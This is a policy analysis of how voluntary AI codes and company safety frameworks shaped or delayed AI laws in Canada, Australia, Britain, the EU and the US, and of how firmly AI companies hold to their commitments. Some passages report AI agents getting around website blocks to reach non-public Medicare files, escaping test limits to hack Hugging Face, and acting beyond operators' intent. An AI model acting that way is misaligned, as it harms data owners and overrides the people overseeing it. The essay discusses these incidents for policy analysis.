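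The code may have slowed the bill slightly, but the bill also had problems that the code did not cause. It was tied to a contested privacy reform, critics thought it left too much for ministers to decide later, and the minority government needed other parties' votes to pass it. Prorogation then ended the bill, along with others that had nothing to do with AI, including one on online harms.

The code could matter more to whether Canada tries again to pass an AI law. Evan Solomon, who became AI minister after the April 2025 election, said that Canada had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation and needed to make sure its economy benefited from AI. His remarks suggest that competition for growth is the main reason the bill has not been revived, although having a code already makes it easier to go without a law. The OECD's database of AI policies still had an entry for the code, *Voluntary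 Code of Conduct* (2026), in July 2026, nearly three years after the code's launch.

### Australia's ten guardrails

In September 2024, the Australian government released a voluntary AI standard together with a proposal for a law. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) set out ten guardrails, including testing, human oversight and a way for people to challenge an AI system's decisions. A government release carried by Scimex, a science news service, described the proposed law's ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI and three options for enacting them.

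The first nine guardrails in the voluntary and mandatory lists matched closely. The tenth voluntary guardrail was about consulting the people an AI system affects, while the tenth mandatory one would have required conformity assessments, which are formal checks that a system meets the rules. The department said that the voluntary standard set expectations for future legislation.

If the mandatory guardrails had passed, they would have been almost identical to the voluntary text. This would have been almost no evidence of anchoring, because the government was already planning the law when it wrote the voluntary text, as the British government was when it wrote its interim online safety code.

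The standard also contained little for frontier developers. Its first version concentrated on organisations that use AI, because they made up most of the businesses concerned and had asked for the most help. The department left the more complex guidance for developers to a later version.

The wait for a law lasted longer than planned. On 21 October 2025, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published simpler guidance with six practices, replacing the ten guardrails. At the end of November, The Guardian's *Labor Rejects Standalone AI Legislation* (2025) reported that the government had decided against a standalone AI law. The government's new national plan stressed AI's economic benefits and relied on existing laws.

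The standard may have made it easier for ministers to give up on the law, since a government that has published guidance can say it has not left businesses without direction, but there is little sign that it did more than that. Ministers simplified the standard a few weeks before they gave up on the law, so both decisions look like part of one move towards lighter rules. If the standard had forestalled the law, one would expect ministers to have kept it strong and cited its success.

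Labor stayed in office after the May 2025 election, so a change of government cannot explain the decision. But Ed Husic, who had championed the guardrails as minister, lost his ministerial post after the election. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic adviser, recommended pausing work on mandatory guardrails. That month President Trump was also threatening tariffs against countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. The tariff threat may have made ministers more cautious, but the government's own explanation supports the economic case much more strongly.

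### What the Medicare breach added

The Australian government returned to the idea of binding rules in July 2026. In his speech *AI in Australia's interests*, Prime Minister Albanese (2026) announced mandatory "Australian Standards for AI" and a bill for early 2027. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* called this a significant change of policy. The speech was mostly about where companies could build data centres, how much power and water they could use, and artists' control over their work.

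Competition for investment was now a reason both to regulate and to limit regulation. Albanese warned that trying to legislate for every risk could cost Australia investment altogether, but also argued that clear national standards would attract it. Companies wanted clarity too, and SBS reported that Anthropic had lobbied for clearer copyright rules in connection with a possible $21.6 billion investment.

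On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got around blocks on a website with statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and reached non-public files. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, so the breach cannot have caused the July decision to legislate, but it seems to have changed what the law would contain. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that the planned laws might now include mandatory reporting of breaches.

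Support for stricter rules grew quickly. In October a committee with members from both main parties recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies. It also wanted companies to be allowed to train new models in Australia only if they gave security agencies early access to them. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the inquiry the company would support mandatory incident reporting.

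On 10 November the government announced a new AI safety regulator and six duties for frontier developers. The New Indian Express's *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) presents the regulator as a direct response to the Medicare incident. The table compares the duties listed in So's *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (2026) with the voluntary standard.

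| Duty planned in 2026 | Closest guardrail in the 2024 standard |
|---|---|
| Maintain security controls during development and deployment | Protect AI systems and manage data |
| Identify and reduce major risks from models | Set up a risk management process |
| Report cybersecurity incidents to the government | None |
| Allow independent assessment of models | Test systems, and keep records that outsiders can check |
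| Publish and maintain safety and security frameworks | Publish an accountability process |
| Adapt to changing standards and rules | None |

The planned law's six duties omit half of the 2024 guardrails, including human oversight, telling people when they are dealing with AI, and letting them challenge its decisions. The duties also apply only to developers of the most advanced models, whereas the guardrails covered risky uses of AI by any organisation.

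The new plan is much closer to the American state laws and to the frameworks that companies already publish. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that nine American and international texts, mostly bills and laws, all included a safety framework, risk assessment, risk reduction and publication. OpenAI has said it will work with the Australian government on drafting the law. If the Australian law is based on any voluntary measure, that measure will therefore probably be the companies' own frameworks rather than the government's standard.

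Much of Australia's planned law could still change. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) notes that the government has not set the penalties or a date for introducing the bill. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government has also accepted a recommendation to consider a new criminal offence. A company could commit the offence if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reports that the parliamentary committee made more than 40 further recommendations in late November.

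### Britain's promise to make the agreements binding

At the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments could help test their models before release. Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, relied on this agreement because it had no legal power to demand access.

The UK's Conservative government of the time came close to making it official policy to let voluntary measures forestall a law. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, one of its conditions for legislating was that ministers lacked confidence that companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively. As long as those measures appeared to work, the government had a stated reason not to propose a law.

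Computer Weekly reported in 2024 that a committee of MPs was concerned by suggestions that the institute had been unable to test unreleased models. If true, this would have strengthened the case for a law under the government's own policy.

Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes the bill ministers were reportedly planning. It would have made companies' existing safety commitments legally binding and given the AI Safety Institute more independence from the government. The law would have been based on voluntary measures even more openly than California's was.

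More than two years after the election, Britain still has no such law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, states that the country has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and that the institute's work has depended on voluntary cooperation. In September, Narayan (2026), the AI minister, told the committee's chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

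American pressure is a more plausible cause of the delay than the election, which explains only the promise. British newspapers reported in February 2025 that ministers had put off the bill because they wanted to stay aligned with the Trump administration, which has opposed even American states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. CSIS reports that the US government briefly considered reviewing the most capable models in 2026, but settled in June for a framework under which companies can volunteer early access.

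Ministers also wanted AI companies to invest in Britain, and in 2025 they talked of a broader bill that would cover copyright as well and would have taken longer to write. In a House of Lords debate published by Parallel Parliament (2026), a speaker complained that the uncertainty left companies "in a state of flux" while they had to prepare for possible heavy-handed measures.

The voluntary agreement may also have contributed to the delay. The institute has no legal powers, so it needs companies' goodwill to see their unreleased models. A law would end that dependence, but a government that proposes one risks losing access before the law passes. This is only an inference from the institute's position, as no minister has given it as a reason for waiting.

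Events in the summer of 2026 made the voluntary arrangement harder to defend. In July, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister in a House of Commons letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that agents had taken consequential actions beyond what their operators intended, including in an incident the institute reported.

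The wait has changed what people want from the law. The bill described in 2024 would mainly have made companies' voluntary promises legally binding. The committee's 2026 report lists ten gaps, including no power to halt a model's deployment, no mandatory incident reporting and no adequate way for victims to get redress. Companies had never promised to let a government stop them. If Britain does legislate, the delay could therefore mean that the law follows the voluntary commitments less closely than it would have in 2025. The list of gaps is so far only a committee's view, and the government can reject it.

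### The EU's code fills in an existing law

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

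The Act leaves the details to a code of practice until European standards bodies write a formal standard. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from companies, researchers and civil society groups. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline and about three weeks before the duties began to apply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

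Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign. Its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

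Signing the code gives a company less legal protection than following Ofcom's online safety codes does in Britain. A signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the Act, but only a formal standard will create a legal presumption of compliance. The practical benefits of signing are larger. Under the Commission's guidelines, officials focus on whether signatories are keeping to the code, and can count a company's commitments in its favour when setting a fine.

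A company that doesn't sign the code has the same duties as one that does, and must show by other adequate means that it meets them. The Commission expects the company to compare its own measures with the code and explain the differences, and warns that the company may receive more requests for information. Meta will therefore find it hard to avoid being measured against the code, even if it refuses to sign.

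The Commission's AI Office said that for the first year it would assume signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment were acting in good faith, and would help them comply. That period ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

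The code is stricter than the American state laws in several respects. It gives companies between two and fifteen days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm. The theft of a model's weights counts as a serious incident even if nobody is hurt. Companies must normally use independent outside evaluators, which the Act does not require. CSIS concludes that the EU's rules cover more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any state law.

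The companies' frameworks still influenced the code, which requires signatories to write a safety framework and lets them define the levels at which a risk becomes unacceptable. The important difference from California's law is that the Commission can evaluate a model itself, require the developer to reduce a risk and, if necessary, restrict the model or take it off the market. A developer with a very lenient threshold could therefore comply with California's law and still face action in Europe.

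### What a statute and a date change

The four cases differ most in what happens if nobody acts. In Canada, Australia and Britain, the voluntary measure continued or fell out of use, while in the EU the duties took effect on the date set in the Act.

What a company can gain from delay depends on whether a statute is already in force. Suppose that following a voluntary code costs it 2 a year and complying with a law would cost 10 a year. With no statute, each year of delay saves the company 8, whether the cause is its own lobbying, an election or a crowded parliamentary timetable. If the statute is already in force, the company has to spend the 10 whether or not it signs the code. Refusing to sign might cost it another 1, because it would have to prove its compliance in some other way.

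Companies would have gained little by obstructing the European code either, because the Act allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if the experts' code was late or inadequate.

When a law sets a date, opponents also have to ask openly for a delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause in parts of the Act. The Commission refused, and the duties on general-purpose models began on time. Mistral then complied by signing the code, as its larger American rivals did.

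The Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, were due in August 2026, but the formal standards meant to explain them were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these duties, some until as late as August 2028. It did not propose the same for general-purpose models, which already had a code. This suggests that a voluntary code can help a law start on time by giving companies something to follow. The comparison is imperfect because the duties on general-purpose models had already begun by then, and suspending them would have been harder than postponing duties that had not started.

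A date given only in a minister's speech protects much less against delay than a date set in law. British ministers spoke in late 2024 of legislating in 2025, but the year passed without a bill. Australia's government could likewise miss its target of early 2027 without a vote in Parliament and without any company breaking a rule. The European Commission, by contrast, needed the European Parliament and national governments to agree before it could change a date in the AI Act.

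## How well AI companies' commitments hold and what that means for future law

An AI company can change its safety framework whenever it likes, unlike a date set in law. How much such a commitment affects a law depends on how long legislators expect it to last, how many companies share it, and whether outsiders would notice a breach.

The agenda-setter model can combine these. In the earlier example, firms raised their practice from 10 to 30 on a scale of strictness, which cut the strictest law that could pass from 90 to 70. Suppose now that only a share *b* of firms takes part, and that legislators expect each of these firms to drop the commitment with probability *q*. If legislators judge the industry by its average practice, the strictest law that can pass is

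90 − 20 × *b* × (1 − *q*)

If 80% of firms take part and legislators think each has a 10% chance of dropping out, the limit is about 76. If they knew the real chance was 50%, they would accept a law of 82. When breaches are hard to see, legislators can settle for the weaker law by mistake. The average probably also gives too little weight to firms that haven't joined, since officials in the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues lost interest in regulation fastest when the last few firms joined.

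### What sixteen companies could show

The most systematic evidence on whether AI companies keep their promises concerns the eight commitments that the White House obtained from 2023 onwards. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They looked for answers in the 16 signatories' own publications up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-question pairs and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team settled the rest.

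| Signed | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| July 2024 | 1 (Apple) | 13.3% |
| All | 16 | 53.3% |

OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%. The lowest scores were for protecting model weights, where eleven companies got zero and the average was about 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but that is impossible with eleven zeros and no full marks.)

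The researchers gave a zero when they found no public evidence, so a company could score zero without breaking its promise. Companies had promised to publish only some of this information, and describing their security in detail may help thieves. Other scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they had no models that produced any.

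The study also did not compare companies' behavior before and after signing, so it does not show whether the commitments changed that behavior. Wang and colleagues suspect that the earliest signatories scored well because their business already fitted the commitments.

The commitments were often too vague to test. Companies committed "generally to empowering trust and safety teams", for example, and nobody can say when a company has failed to do that. A legislator who wanted to cite a missed commitment as a reason for a law, as the European Commission did with the carmakers, would first have to win an argument about what the commitment meant.

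### Promises that now depend on rivals

Since publishing their frameworks, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all made part of what they promised depend on what their competitors do.

Anthropic made the largest change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic said this applied whether or not other developers did the same. It replaced the commitment on 24 February 2026, 29 months after first publishing the policy.

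In the 8 July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace the company's whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress, but only in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the risk is contained. A law would matter most when the race is close and one rival is careless, and in that situation Anthropic does not promise a delay, although it says it would strongly consider one.

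Anthropic (2026) explained that its fixed thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory trials were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished. The company added that the political climate had turned against regulation and that it could not reach the highest levels of security alone. It argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development.

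The rewrite also tightened some commitments. Anthropic must now publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and it must get an outside review of any heavily redacted report on a highly capable model. In April 2026, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers.

GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, welcomed the reports in its assessment *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, but noted that they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. It thought being honest about limits was better than leaving in place a commitment Anthropic would not follow. It also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

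OpenAI had already moved in this direction in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". The old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so this change was smaller than it sounds. A clause about competitors was a larger change. According to The Decoder, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, as long as overall risk does not rise. OpenAI also promised new reports on how well its safeguards work.

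Google DeepMind revised its framework twice in 2025. In February it said that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, reasoning that its safeguards would protect society only if everyone had them. In September it added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale and extended the framework to models that might resist human control.

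Companies are most tempted to change a commitment when it starts to constrain them. In May 2025, the same month Anthropic first applied its stricter security standard, it widened the list of insiders the standard did not have to stop. It explained that the relevant threats were more likely to come from users getting around a model's safeguards than from theft. Similarly, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached the framework's most serious thresholds.

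However, OpenAI did apply the existing framework first. Its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, announced that the Astra model had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks and therefore needed stronger safeguards. Anthropic has also gone beyond its written promises. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company postponed a model in November and might postpone it again in January. The delay may not have been much of a sacrifice, since Anthropic's shares jumped on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

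Legislators can conclude from this record that the companies will probably keep testing their models and publishing something. They have much less reason to expect that a promise to hold back a dangerous model will still be in place when a company has to act on it.

The state laws only partly fix this. OpenAI and Anthropic now both keep legal compliance documents separate from their voluntary frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the voluntary framework may go further than the law and define catastrophic risk differently. A promise that appears only in the voluntary framework would probably be harder for a state to enforce.

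### The antitrust suit

American antitrust law makes it risky for AI companies to agree on restraint together, which would be the obvious solution if each company's restraint depends on its rivals. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company). The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reported that the suit accuses the companies' leaders of forming an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown.

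The plaintiffs have to show that the companies made an agreement. Companies that independently decide to do the same thing have not broken the law, even if each knows what the others are doing. Public statements in favour of slowing down are therefore fairly weak evidence, since a chief executive can support slowing down, or say so to influence a government, without making an agreement with a rival. Promises that depend on competitors' conduct are a little closer to inviting them to agree, although Anthropic's policy only commits it to respond to what it observes.

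The suit could discourage voluntary measures even if it fails, because lawyers may advise companies to avoid discussing restraint at all. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts consulted opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Cigarette companies asked for similar antitrust protection in 1969, but Congress passed a law instead.

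Antitrust law affects what companies can volunteer to do. They can publish frameworks and compare testing methods at little legal risk, but a joint promise to train models more slowly would restrict output, which is what antitrust law exists to prevent. For this reason alone, voluntary AI measures are likely to contain much more disclosure than restraint, and a law modelled on them would have the same imbalance. But companies are generally allowed to lobby together for a law, so rivals that cannot legally agree to slow training can still ask Congress to require it.

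### Federal proposals to replace state laws

Congress has so far rejected attempts to override state AI laws. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reported that technology companies had apparently failed to get a preemption clause into that year's defence bill. President Trump then ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reported that this effort had stalled in the courts by June 2026.

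Several texts competed to become the national rule during 2026, and they differ enormously in what developers would have to do.

| | What it asks for | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| House draft, June | Duties for frontier developers, some in line with state laws | Bars laws on developing models for three years |
| White House offer, June | Laws on children's online safety, age checks and digital copies of people | Blocks state AI laws |
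| Senate draft, September | A duty of care, with federal power to block unsafe models | Overrides state AI laws |
| White House accord, September | Voluntary controls and audits | None |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the House draft, the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that they called it a starting point. The Institute for Law & AI considered it the best federal attempt so far but argued that Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption of state laws and stronger federal powers. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) also thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

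Stan (2026) reports in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* that the White House's June offer would have exchanged preemption of state AI laws for bills such as the Kids Online Safety Act, which are not about frontier AI safety.

The Senate draft is closer to SB 1047 than to any law the states have passed. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a duty of care for AI companies and a power to stop unsafe releases. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which contained a similar duty, in 2024, when companies' frameworks were newer and their models had not yet broken into other companies' systems.

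Two weeks after reports of that draft, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers: controls on the models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no legal duty, but it states that putting the measures into law may eventually make sense.

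People who were there disagreed about what the accord meant. In Basu's (2026) *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei calls it only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks presents it as companies accepting responsibility for safety. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. An accord with this backing could forestall a law, but there is little evidence so far that this one has. Congress had an election within six weeks and might not have passed the Senate draft anyway.

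### The Congress that sits from January 2027

Bills that the outgoing Congress has not passed will lapse in early January and have to be reintroduced. Democrats won both houses in November. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto.

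If Congress and the president cannot agree on a federal law, California's law stays in force and those of New York and Illinois begin to apply. Democrats who like these state laws can accept that outcome more easily than companies that want a single standard. These Democrats should therefore be able to demand more in return for preemption than they could have in 2024, when failure to agree left developers with no such duties. They would lose this advantage if courts struck down the state laws.

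In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes what Anthropic would like in a federal law: compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies with access like an employee's, and limits on how fast AI can improve itself and on the pace of frontier development more generally. He presents Anthropic's own voluntary steps, including its first embedded evaluators, as a demonstration. In Denicolò's model, this could be useful evidence that such measures are affordable. But a company that acts first also gains if the law adopts the methods it already uses.

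### A national minimum or a national maximum

Suppose Congress requires every large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. If the law lets states add requirements, the Illinois audits can go ahead in 2028. If it bars states from regulating the same subject, it cancels the audits before any take place. The developers' federal duties could be identical in both cases, so whether the law strengthens or weakens the present rules depends on its preemption clause.

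Illinois cannot protect its audits by accepting only equivalent federal rules, because a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state one. How much of a state's law survives therefore depends on the wording of the federal preemption clause. The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* quotes the House draft as barring state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", but not laws that apply to activities at or after a model's deployment. A state could probably still require a report when a company releases a model, but probably could not make the company assess a model it is still training. A safety framework covers both stages, so companies and states would spend years arguing about which parts a state could still require.

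The three-year limit makes the House draft less permanent than it looks, but temporary rules can be hard to remove. By the end of the three years, companies would have built their procedures around the federal duties, and Congress could renew the bar, as the EU renewed its exemption for message scanning.

A federal minimum could also become a maximum if companies do only what it requires. Companies would still write the details of their frameworks, so if Anthropic makes a promise conditional on what its rivals do, a law requiring it to follow its framework would enforce only the conditional promise. Congress could let an agency reject weakened frameworks, much as the Consumer Product Safety Commission can reject revisions to the toy standard.

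### Designing commitments that leave room for a law

The design of an interim commitment can make it less likely to weaken or delay the law that follows. Each option below has some support from earlier cases but also has a drawback.

An expiry date forces people to decide what comes next, as it did with the EU's scanning exemption. However, the date may pass without a replacement, as happened with the American chemical security programme in 2023. The 2023 White House commitments avoided this by lasting until regulations covered the same issues, but without an expiry date they put no pressure on anyone to write those regulations.

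Numerical targets worked well for cars because officials could measure emissions in a standard test. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a model makes a biological attack more likely, as Anthropic's experience with thresholds shows. Numerical targets are better suited to procedures, such as how many days a company takes to report an incident or what share of its models outsiders test before release. Research targets can also work. Anthropic promised that by 1 January 2027 it would have an internal system as good at finding ways around its safeguards as everyone in its public reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met that goal in October, but the company itself judged whether it had succeeded.

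Public records of compliance let outsiders judge whether companies kept their commitments, as the federal register of toxic releases did for Responsible Care. Wang and colleagues recommend something similar for AI, such as a report, six months after companies sign, on what each has done and whether it would have done so anyway. Companies can fairly object that some security details should stay secret. They may also record fewer problems if they have to publish them, unless the commitment specifies what to count.

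The children's privacy programmes are evidence both for and against outside verification, because regulators had to step in when the certifier TRUSTe skipped its checks. Verifiers therefore need oversight themselves. They also have to examine the right thing, which the auditors of Responsible Care's management systems apparently did not. The White House accord calls for outside auditors, but these problems will remain if companies choose their auditors freely and keep the results private.

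A commitment that covered all the leading firms would avoid the main weakness of the chemical industry's security code. Six companies signed the accord. Amazon and Microsoft did not, although both had signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Full coverage may protect the public better for now, but it also does the most to reduce demand for a law, so it may make one harder to pass. Waiting for everyone to sign also lets the most reluctant company influence the text.

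A commitment can counter that effect if its terms state that it does not settle the law, as the terms of the carmakers' pledge did. The accord's statement that laws may eventually make sense is far weaker, because it doesn't specify what failure would trigger legislation.

The objection to all of these, especially the last, is that firms may decline to volunteer. Suppose a pledge costs a company 2 a year and a law would cost it 10. If the pledge cuts the chance of a law next year from 60% to 30%, it saves the company 3 on average, which is more than the pledge costs. If a clause about future legislation keeps the chance at 50%, the pledge saves only 1, and the company is better off refusing.

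However, recruiting also gives companies a reason to volunteer. Amodei reports that many people joined Anthropic because of its reputation for responsible practices, and that rivals became more interested in those practices when they lost recruits over them. The carmakers accepted demanding terms because they believed the threat of a law. A president who tells AI companies to police themselves has much less to threaten them with, so states and the new Congress may have more influence over what companies promise.
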